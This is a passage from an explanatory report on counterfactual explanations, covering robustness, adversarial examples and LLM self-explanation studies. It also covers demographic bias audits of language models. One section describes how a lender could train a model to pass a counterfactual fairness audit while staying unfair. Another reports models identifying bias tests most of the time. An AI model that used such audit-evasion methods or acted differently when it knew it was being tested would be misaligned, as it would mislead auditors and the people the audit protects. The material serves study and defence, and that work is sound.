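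Perturbing a counterfactual shows what happens if a person's features don't end up exactly as planned. Virgolin and Fracaros treat the features that an explanation tells people to change separately from those it leaves alone. For the features to change, they add the effort of making up for the largest likely setback to the counterfactual's distance from the original input. For the others, they draw 64 random perturbations and record the share that keep the desired decision. They found that ordinary counterfactuals often fail under such perturbations, and that reaching the desired decision afterward can take much more effort than the original advice or become impossible. Searches that accounted for perturbations found more robust counterfactuals, and did so more easily when the perturbations affected the features to change.

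An analyst can also perturb the original input and see how far its counterfactual moves. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measure instability as the expected distance between the counterfactuals of the original and perturbed inputs. For a linear model with d features and random noise of variance 1 in each, they prove that the expected squared distance is d − 1, or 19 with twenty features. Most of that distance arises because the two inputs start in different places. The recommended step from an input to its counterfactual always points straight at the boundary, and its expected squared change is only 1 for any number of features. A measure of whether similar people get similar advice should therefore compare the steps as well as the counterfactuals.

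For retraining, the usual metric is the share of old counterfactuals that the new model accepts. It can fall sharply even when the model barely changes. If applicants are spread evenly over incomes of 20 to 80 and savings of 0 to 40, moving the pocket's edge from 42 to 43 changes the decision for 0.8 per cent of them. But the new model would refuse the old nearest counterfactuals of about 71 per cent of refused applicants. Asking everyone for 1 more unit of income would have kept all of those explanations valid. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that counterfactuals can fail when the data shift, and may not carry over between equally good models. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) raises the possibility that counterfactuals that resemble real data might survive changes to a model better. The counterfactual (44, 14) does so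 in this example.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input with a tiny alteration that flips a model's decision, although nothing meaningful about the case has changed. Suppose a model scores a picture by adding up 784 weighted pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score goes up by

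784 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.78.

That could be enough for the model to read a 3 as an 8, though nobody would see a difference.

The altered picture passes the validity check because the decision changes. It is also very close to the original, at a straight-line distance of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, whereas turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. A search for the nearest counterfactual will therefore rank it above a picture in which someone has redrawn the digit. Counting the changed features would flag this example, which alters all 784 pixels, but not one that alters only a few.

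Researchers disagree about how to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier proposal to define an adversarial example as a counterfactual that the model misclassifies. They instead count an altered input as adversarial if no single feature has changed by more than a set amount. The choice of definition matters for loans, where nobody can spot a misclassification by eye. Under the earlier proposal, (42, 10) would be adversarial if people with those finances usually default. Querying the model can't show whether they do, because that depends on the borrowers.

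### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) tried to identify such faults from the training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, they call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the model's decision changing along the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no such case, so it probably reflects an accident of training.

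To look for pockets around an input, Laugel and colleagues:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training case with a different decision, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Fill the ball with random points and keep those that get the other decision.
3. Join points that lie close together into clusters. Any cluster that contains the training case is justified.
4. Widen the search, one shell at a time, to see whether the remaining clusters connect to other training cases. Those that never do are unjustified.

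Depending on the dataset and model, between 29 and 81 per cent of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The highest figure came from a random forest that predicted reoffending. These percentages overstate the danger, because a case counted even if very few of the counterfactual points near it were unjustified. On a dataset of iris flowers, 41 per cent of cases had at least one, but on average only 0.05 per cent of the nearby counterfactual points were unjustified. The problem was much more serious for reoffending, where the average was 27 per cent.

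Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactual points were unjustified. The methods returned justified counterfactuals 63 to 100 per cent of the time. The lowest rate came from the iris data. On the more realistic reoffending data, the rate was at least 94 per cent, so the searches seldom returned unjustified counterfactuals there.

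The definition also covers some counterfactuals that one might want to reject. The lender's pocket is attached to the main approved region, so a path leads from (42, 10) to any approved borrower with an income of 60. The counterfactual therefore counts as justified even if the lender has never had a customer in the pocket. Later researchers have mostly measured how close a counterfactual is to real cases, which is a stricter test here and easier to compute when there are many features.

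### Models trained to mislead an auditor

Auditors sometimes use counterfactuals to check for discrimination. If women need larger changes than men to get a loan, the model may be treating them unfairly. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a dishonest lender could train an unfair model to pass this check.

Their method exploits the tendency of gradient searches to settle in poor local minima. First, they train a model together with a small fixed change, δ, so that the model is accurate and adding δ to a favoured applicant's data brings a favourable decision. They then adjust the model so that searches from the original data end at distant minima, with changes of similar size for both groups, while searches from the altered data end close by. In their example, changing a man's age by half a year leads the search to a much easier way to get approved.

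"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" tested four search methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, on German credit data and on data about crime in American communities. With Wachter's search on the crime data, the average distance between the original data and the counterfactual was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other, so an auditor would have seen almost no disparity. Adding a small change, δ, to the other group's data before the search cut its average distance by a factor of about 20, to 1.8. In the other seven combinations of method and dataset, the distance fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. The manipulated models were at most about 3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

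Slack and colleagues measured the size of both changes from the person's original data, so the smaller change was already available and the auditor's search missed it. An exact search would have found it, which is a practical reason to care whether a counterfactual is minimal. The attack also assumes that the lender knows which search the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues did not test whether it works against a different one.

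Several defences reduced the advantage on the crime data. Starting Wachter's search from a noisy copy of the input cut it from a factor of 20 to 1.2, although the model's accuracy fell to 75 per cent. Searching over fewer features also helped, as did using a smaller model, though the smaller model was less accurate too. Later work studied models that nobody had tampered with. Fokkema and colleagues proved a year later that such models can also force abrupt jumps in advice, and Virgolin and Fracaros designed a search that protects against ordinary bad luck.

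### Two models with the same accuracy

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) tested whether equally accurate models offer similar counterfactuals. They used pictures of shapes, handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries. In each model, a pretrained *encoder* turns the input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a linear *head* uses the embedding to assign a class. They trained only the heads.

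They ran the same search on every model:

1. Start at the input's embedding and take the class with the second-highest score as the target.
2. Move a short way in the direction that raises the target's score.
3. If the new point is farther from the start than a fixed radius, pull it back to that radius.
4. Stop when the predicted class changes or the allowed number of steps runs out.

The step size, radius and number of steps were the same for all models on a given dataset. Gemou and colleagues recorded the *flip rate* (the share of inputs whose class changed), the average distance moved and the average number of steps.

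They related the results to two geometric measures. One estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the gap between the top two scores by the rate at which that gap can change:

distance ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖,

where z is the embedding and g(z) is the gap. If the gap is 3 and can shrink by at most 0.5 per unit of movement, the boundary is 6 units away. The other measure, *local support*, is the distance from z to the twentieth-nearest real example of the target class. A small value means that real examples of that class are close by.

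For each dataset, Gemou and colleagues compared the two encoders with the closest accuracy:

| Dataset | Encoders | Gap in accuracy | Gap in flip rate | Gap in average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 65 points | 47 |
| Shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 53 points | 57 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 27 points | 29 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 19 points | 44 |
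| Posters and plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 15 points | 6 |

On MNIST, the two models differed in accuracy by one percentage point, but the same search changed one model's predictions far more often than the other's. Matching the models by prediction loss instead of accuracy gave the same pattern. The gaps may partly reflect scale, because each encoder has its own units and a fixed radius could be a large distance in one embedding space and a small one in another. When Gemou and colleagues varied the search settings, the ranking of models stayed broadly stable, but changes to the step size and radius disturbed it more than a change of optimizer did.

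Their experiment with retrained heads avoids the problem of scale. They kept each encoder fixed and trained several heads on the same embeddings, changing only the random starting values. Across 23 combinations of dataset and encoder, the flip rate varied by 6 to 59 points between heads, while accuracy varied by no more than 3 points in all but one combination. The widest spread in flip rate came from posters and plots with ViT and RoBERTa as encoders, where accuracy varied by only 2 points. This is strong evidence that retraining a model can change which counterfactuals a search finds, even when its accuracy barely changes.

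They also moved the boundary by varying the penalty on large weights. The farther the boundary lay from the data on average, the lower the flip rate, while accuracy hardly changed. On held-out examples, boundary distance predicted success much better than accuracy or loss, and adding local support improved the predictions further. The result for boundary distance is partly built into the design. With a linear head, the formula gives essentially the exact distance to the boundary between the top two classes, so it should predict whether a search confined to a fixed radius can cross it. The further improvement from local support is less obvious.

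A flip can also end far from any real example of the new class, so Gemou and colleagues counted these unsupported flips separately from supported ones. Models with higher flip rates generally had more supported flips. The chest X-ray dataset had more failed searches and fewer supported flips than the other datasets, probably because the differences between healthy lungs and lungs with pneumonia are subtle.

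A small case study tested a modified search that added a reward for approaching real examples of the target class and rescaled the step size and radius. The ordinary search had failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped 11.3 units from real 3s. The modified search succeeded and ended 6.1 units away. Because several settings changed at once, it isn't clear which one made the difference.

All these searches change embeddings, and there may be no picture with the final embedding. A flip rate of 80 per cent therefore wouldn't mean that 80 per cent of the pictures have a realistic counterfactual. The experiments also don't show how models behave when the encoder and head are trained together.

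### Many searches as a measurement

Repeating a counterfactual search over a random sample of people measures the decision space as a whole, rather than one person's options. For the lender, with applicants spread evenly as before, 43 per cent of those refused are within a scaled distance of 1 from approval. A survey of nearest counterfactuals would estimate this share, and estimating it for other distances would show how refused applicants are distributed behind the boundary.

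The estimate depends on the search as well as the model. A search that could change only income would give 38 per cent, because it would miss applicants who need to change both features. Any search that sometimes fails to find a counterfactual that exists gives too low a figure, so a low flip rate may mean either that the decision boundary is far away or that the search is poor.

A grid doesn't have this problem, but it spends most of its queries far from the boundary. Repeated searches concentrate on the parts of the boundary nearest to real people and locate them more precisely. They can miss an approved region entirely if everyone has a nearer one, whereas a fine enough grid would find it. A grid or random points are therefore better for estimating what share of the space receives approval, and repeated searches are better for measuring how far people are from a different decision.

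Repeated searches can also show which features matter for reversing decisions. Among the lender's refused applicants, 95 per cent have a nearest counterfactual that changes income, and 32 per cent have one that changes savings. Income also ranks first in the Sobol indices and Shapley effects. But savings had a Shapley effect of only 0.08, even though almost a third of refused applicants would be advised to change them.

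### Training models to have better counterfactuals

Most remedies improve the search for counterfactuals, but Altmeyer and colleagues change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals and adjust the model so that real examples of the target class score higher than the counterfactuals. As training continues, the counterfactuals have to look more like real examples. Altmeyer and colleagues also train the model to keep its original decision on counterfactuals from early in each search, before any feature has changed much, which makes the model harder to fool with adversarial examples. The method is also meant to make the model rely less on features that can't change, such as age.

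They compared the resulting networks with conventionally trained ones on nine datasets. The average distance between counterfactuals and real examples fell by 15.6 per cent overall. It fell by 59 per cent on synthetic circles, by about 10 per cent on three of the four real tabular datasets, and hardly at all on the fourth, a census dataset. Their headline figure of up to 90 per cent comes from a second measure on the circles alone. With some features locked, the average size of the required change fell by 18.5 per cent overall, but rose by 18 per cent on a credit-card dataset and by 35 per cent on MNIST, where small adversarial changes had been enough to alter the conventionally trained network's decisions.

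The networks were also much more resistant to adversarial attacks, and their accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially on only one dataset. But the searches succeeded less often, with validity on the census data dropping from 99 to 68 per cent. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that longer searches can raise validity. They calculated realism and cost only for valid counterfactuals, however, so some of the gains may come from leaving out the hard cases, as with Nelder–Mead. The gains are most convincing where validity was 100 per cent under both kinds of training. On California housing data, for instance, the cost with age locked fell by 44 per cent.

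### When attributions and counterfactuals disagree

Altmeyer and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients to measure how much each network relied on the locked features. If these attributions and counterfactuals measured the same thing, a network that relied less on a person's age should offer smaller changes when age is locked. On three of the nine datasets, reliance and the size of the changes moved in opposite directions.

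| Dataset | Attribution to locked features, conventional training | Attribution to locked features, counterfactual training | Cost with those features locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.16 | 0.71 | fell 66% |
| Credit-card default | 0.20 | 0.00 | rose 18% |
| MNIST | 0.35 | 0.17 | rose 35% |

The two measures could both be right, because the counterfactual measure depends on how far the other features have to move to reach the decision boundary, while the attribution divides up a difference in score. Altmeyer and colleagues also suspect that the reference input they used for Integrated Gradients was unsuitable for the first dataset. To find out whether locking age makes a loan harder to get, an analyst should lock it and run the counterfactual search.

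A similar disagreement arises between SHAP and a one-at-a-time test. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts heart disease and plotted the SHAP values for age of one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, which suggests that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. But when the researchers raised the patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of other features can also change with age, which the plot doesn't show.

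### A tested region around the point

People who receive a counterfactual tend to assume more than it guarantees. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, who is told that a balance of $14,000 would get her a loan. She plans to save for two years. By then she will be 34, her income may have risen, and she may have saved more than the target. Her plan relies on the assumption that the model would still approve her with all those differences, which the counterfactual alone doesn't show.

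A *regional counterfactual* gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single point. Günther and colleagues cite research in which people found this form easier to understand. Their own proposal, the *Explanation Card*, adds such a region to an ordinary counterfactual and explains in plain language what the recipient can conclude from it. The card covers three properties:

- *Monotonicity*: whether going beyond the recommended value of a feature keeps the favourable decision.
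- *Stability of the counterfactual*: a box of values around the counterfactual within which every input gets the favourable decision.
- *Stability around the input*: a box around the person's present values within which everyone gets a refusal and the same change would reverse it.

Either box is enough to make the explanation informative in the sense of the group's earlier theorem, because it determines the decision for a whole region, but monotonicity alone is not enough.

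The boxes are easy to find for a decision tree. Every route through the tree ends in a *leaf*, and the questions along the way set limits on the features. All inputs within those limits get the same decision, so the counterfactual's leaf is its box. To find the box around the input, the provider shifts the counterfactual's box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps the input's leaf.

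In one example, Günther and colleagues trained a tree on German credit data and used DiCE to find a counterfactual for an applicant with no savings. The card's advice is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, this advice holds as long as savings stay above 100 and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might. The same advice applies to similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100. A sensible applicant might well open a checking account at the same time as a savings account, and the bare counterfactual includes no warning against this.

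A card from another tree, one that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and a 32-hour week, but it is valid only if the person's education goes no further than a master's.

The lender's nearest counterfactual, (42, 10), has no box around it because it lies on the edge of the approved region. If the lender recommended (43, 11) instead, it could promise on the card that any income above 42 with savings between 10 and 30 would be approved. It could also extend the advice to refused applicants with incomes between 39 and 42 and savings between 5 and 25. Our applicant would then learn about the ceiling on savings, but would need to make a slightly larger change.

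A box read off a single tree is certain to hold, but a neural network has no leaves from which to read one. A provider could instead sample points from a proposed box, as Virgolin and Fracaros do, though they warn that a perfect score is no guarantee. If 4 per cent of a box leads to refusal, 64 random points will all miss that part about 7 per cent of the time. A card also describes only the current model. If the lender retrains the model before the applicant comes back, it has to check the box again or promise to honour the old one.

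## Language models tested with both methods

A large language model can serve as a decision model when someone describes a loan applicant or a patient in words and asks a yes-or-no question. If the user then asks what would have changed the answer, the model can write an altered description of the case without running a search. This *self-generated counterfactual* is only a guess, because the model hasn't checked whether the altered description would change its answer.

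Researchers can check whether a counterfactual is valid by giving the model the altered description in a new conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence the result. Checking that the change is minimal is even harder for text than for tables of numbers, because nobody can list every possible text.

### Three fully mapped decision spaces

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) built decision spaces small enough to query at every point. A template turned each combination of feature values into a short description.

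| Question | Features (number of values) | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age (80), education (24) | 1,920 |
| Is this house worth more than $1.5 million? | Area (20), bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4) | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age (11), sex (2), blood pressure (8), cholesterol (11) | 1,936 |

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Each model first answered the question for every input, a full grid test that gives a complete record of the model's decisions. The researchers then asked the model to revise each input so that its answer would be the opposite. Using the record, they could check whether the revision was valid and how much closer the nearest valid one was to the original input. They compared the model's counterfactuals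 only with its own decisions, so it didn't matter whether the model was right about incomes or house prices.

The distance between two inputs is the change in each feature divided by that feature's full range, averaged over the features. Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000, and the nearest input that reverses the prediction is the same person at age 34. That input is (4/79)/2 = 0.025 away. If the model's counterfactual is instead a 45-year-old with a master's degree, one step up the education scale, its distance is (15/79 + 1/23)/2 = 0.117, which overshoots the nearest counterfactual by about 0.09.

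The table gives averages over the seven models for two requests, one for any revision that would reverse the answer and one for the smallest such revision.

| Dataset | Request | Valid | Average overshoot of valid answers | Exactly the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
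| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When the models could make any change, nearly all their counterfactuals were valid, but most went far past the boundary. On the income data, an overshoot of 0.13 equals adding 20 unnecessary years of age. The counterfactuals from o3 were always valid on all three datasets, but they overshot by an average of 0.42 on house prices. When the task was to bring a house above $1.5 million, 46 per cent of o3's answers were the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That change would reverse almost any model's decision, so it reveals very little about where this model's boundary lies. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9 per cent of these counterfactuals were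 the nearest possible.

The second request explained how to compute the distance and asked for a revision just across the model's decision boundary. Validity fell sharply, mostly because the edits were too small to reach the boundary. Exact matches rose to 14.9 per cent overall, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any dataset.

The small overshoots under this request are less impressive than they look, because they are measured only on valid answers. A very small edit is valid mainly when the original input is already next to the boundary. For such an input, a rule that always moved one feature one step in the right direction would often find the nearest counterfactual too.

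Either kind of failure could mislead a doctor. For example, a model might rate a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk but rate the same patient as low-risk at 130. A counterfactual of 110 is true but makes the patient seem much further from a low-risk rating than they are. A counterfactual of 132 looks more precise but is false, because the model would still rate the patient as high-risk at that pressure.

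With Llama 3.3 70B, the pattern held under three other distance measures, including Wachter's. Validity was 100 per cent when the model was asked for any change and 12 to 13 per cent when it was asked for the smallest. The pattern also held under twenty rewordings of each request.

If a model's decision boundary moved whenever the question was reworded, no counterfactual could be reliably valid. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question, then put them all to Llama 3.3 70B at a setting that makes its answers more random. The decisions varied only in a narrow strip along the boundary, and 91.4 per cent of the model's invalid counterfactuals were invalid under every version. The test covered only one model and the simplest dataset, but it rules out an unstable boundary as the cause of most of that model's failures.

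### Why the counterfactuals miss

Weak arithmetic could explain part of the problem. In a separate test, the models had to pick which of four houses was nearest to a given house. The models without extended reasoning chose correctly in 58 to 72 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The three reasoning models scored between 98 and 100 per cent, but their smallest-change counterfactuals were still mostly invalid.

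Mayne and colleagues also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts for house prices. The model compared distances correctly, but it treated the boundary as belonging to an outside system that it couldn't inspect. It never tried to predict its own answer to the revised house. They then gave it a six-step plan for proposing candidates, predicting its own answer to each and adjusting. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and the predictions were often wrong. One suggested reason is that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation.

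The failures are well established for these seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, but thirty texts from one model are weak evidence about the cause. The failures would probably be worse with more than four features, since there would be more ways to miss the nearest point.

A program that can query the model avoids the problem by starting from a valid counterfactual that overshoots and using binary search to work back to the boundary. If only the area of a house has changed, about five queries are enough to find the boundary among the 20 possible areas. When several features have changed, the result is still valid and right at the boundary, but it isn't guaranteed to be the nearest counterfactual.

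### Flip rates that rise with model size

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got more encouraging results. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each model labelled a text, rewrote it with minimal changes meant to flip the label, and then labelled the new version. The share of rewrites that flipped the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

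Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. This is partly because they tested only models with at least 27 billion parameters. In the film-review task with the basic prompt, Llama's flip rate rose mostly below that size, from 3 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 8 billion, and reached only 82 per cent at 70 billion.

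The tasks also differ in how precisely a model must locate its own decision boundary. A film review contains words that express the label directly. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" makes a review more positive to any competent reader, and a model can make that change without locating its threshold. Nothing in "a 34-year-old with a bachelor's degree" shows on which side of $50,000 the model will put that person. The two teams tested different releases of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With the basic prompt, the model's rewrites flipped 82 per cent of the film reviews and 87 per cent of the inference cases. When the prompt asked for the smallest change on the mapped datasets, the rewrites flipped only 10 to 25 per cent of cases.

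Finally, the two teams define minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text survives, while Mayne and colleagues measure how far a counterfactual goes beyond the nearest one. If changing two words would flip the classification of a 200-word review and a model changes twenty, the rewrite keeps 90 per cent of the words but makes ten times as many changes as necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to the original doesn't prove that a rewrite is the smallest possible change. Their high flip rates are therefore compatible with the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues found.

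One of their variations points to a similar trade-off, in which an explanation can become more convincing to a human reader while becoming less accurate about the model. They told each model to list the words responsible for its label and then change only words from that list. Of the three prompts they tried, this one kept the rewrites closest to the original in 15 of 20 settings, but it didn't reliably increase the flip rate. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the rate fell from 94 to 83 per cent. The edits also looked more reasonable, because more of them fell on passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

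### Predicting neighbouring cases from an explanation

A self-explanation can be informative even if it contains no counterfactual. If it gives a patient's age as the main reason for a diagnosis, a reader should be better able to predict the model's answer for an older patient. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-explanations improve such predictions for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

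For each pair, the test went as follows:

1. The model under test answered the first case and explained its answer.
2. A second language model, the predictor, saw the first case, the answer and the neighbouring case, and predicted the answer to the neighbour.
3. The predictor tried again with the explanation added.
4. The model under test answered the neighbouring case, which showed whether each prediction was right.

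Averaged over five predictors, explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The headline figures of 11 to 37 per cent express this as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, removing about 35 per cent of the errors (9.55/27.5).

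Not all of that improvement comes from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. The difference was consistent, so the models' own explanations do seem to contain something that other models can't supply, but any capable model that agreed with the answer could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

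Explanations also reduced a bias in the predictors. When the tested model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with one. To make that correction, a predictor may need to know only roughly which features matter, not exactly where the boundary is. This is probably why explanations can help with prediction even though models place their own counterfactuals so badly.

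The gain varied with model size similarly to flip rates. Among the Qwen 3 models, it rose steadily from 11 per cent for the smallest to 36 per cent for the largest, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

In 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count can include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. In one example, a self-driving car will kill four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle against active intervention, but chose to swerve when the men and women were exchanged. Explanations of such moral choices were the least useful overall, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a diabetes dataset.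 For one mid-sized Gemma model, explanations of moral choices made predictions considerably worse.

### Which changes make a fair test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues chose real neighbouring cases because they objected to the perturbations in earlier tests of explanations. Many of those tests change one feature or concept at a time, so they can't show whether an explanation captures an interaction, such as the one in the earlier lender example, where extra income and extra savings lead to approval only when combined.

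Other tests insert random words before adjectives or verbs and check whether the explanation mentions a word that changed the answer. Most random words are irrelevant to the decision, and some make the text incoherent. A language model can filter out incoherent sentences, but it will miss some.

Changing one concept without the others that depend on it can also create impossible cases. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied an earlier method to their own data, it produced a breast-cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. It also produced an executive on an entry-level salary, a combination that didn't occur in their data. Hooker and Mentch raised the same objection to shuffling features, and it applies equally to text.

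Their alternative compares pairs of records that already exist in a dataset and differ in one or two features. Every case is realistic, and pairs that differ in two features can test how those features interact, but the analyst no longer controls what changes. For one income prediction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an explanation that mentioned neither race nor marital status, yet its answer was different for the paired record, which differed in those attributes. This comparison shows that the explanation left something out, but an auditor would have to change only race to find out whether race alone would have changed the answer.

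### Changing only who the person is

Audits for discrimination repeat a one-at-a-time test across a sample of cases. In each case, the auditor changes only the details that indicate a person's group and compares the model's answers.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes one of the largest such studies, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as having a low income. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care,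 invasive procedures or mental-health assessment for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental-health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups at about six to seven times the comparison rate. The main differences remained after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The meaning of a ratio like that depends on the comparison. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that Omar and colleagues compared each model's answers with a physician baseline and with the model's own answers to the same case without identifying details. A gap between a model and physicians can partly reflect a general tendency to recommend too much, so only the second comparison isolates the effect of the identifying details.

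A smaller audit with newer models and tighter controls found almost no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Their main comparisons used applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races and genders. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications, for a total of 40,726 requests. Vohra and Ravikiran specified their main test before collecting any data.

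None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Without the correction, about two would look significant by chance. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points in favour of White names, on a base rate of 56 per cent. Being first on the list raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the ranking. That is about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, although the data don't rule out that the two effects are equal.

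A null result means little if the test couldn't have found an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, and their analysis recovered the large ones well but couldn't distinguish the smallest from zero. For hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as one that an earlier audit had reported, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage.

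Vohra and Ravikiran also found a reason to distrust simpler designs. When the four applications differed in only one detail (the name, a hobby or a neighbourhood), the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. For the main ranking test, the researchers therefore mixed stronger and weaker applications, with each race appearing equally often at every level of quality.

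### Names, labels and repeated runs

An audit that uses names to signal race may get different results from one that uses other signals. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four signals: a first name, a dialect, a record of earlier conversations and an explicit label. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, and recorded how each signal changed the answer to each question.

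With the same kind of signal, the shifts for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When different kinds of signal indicated the same group, the correlation was only 0.66. The choice of signal therefore affected the answers more than the group did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to receive more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others, so an auditor who used only one signal could have reached either conclusion.

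Randomness also complicates the results. If a model gives one answer in 90 per cent of runs and another in 10 per cent, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which six models changed their clinical decisions in 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of repeated runs. A count of changed answers is evidence of bias only if it exceeds the count from repeating the prompt unchanged.

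Their own audit used this baseline. In its larger part, 24 configurations of 17 models assessed patients in pain. The patients were of four races and two sexes, indicated by either an explicit label or a name. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was weaker, since the first part of the audit, with four models, couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male reference patient, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses and another in 93 per cent.

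These null results don't refute the findings of Omar and colleagues, who also varied income, housing and sexual orientation. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that found harmful changes in priority linked to a history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or substance use, but not to race, language or insurance status. The evidence that descriptions of social circumstances affect medical recommendations is now stronger than the evidence that a name does.

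### Both tests on the same 150 questions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models a counterfactual task and a demographic test, both using the same 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. For the counterfactual task, they chose a different answer option as the target. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and then answer the changed question.

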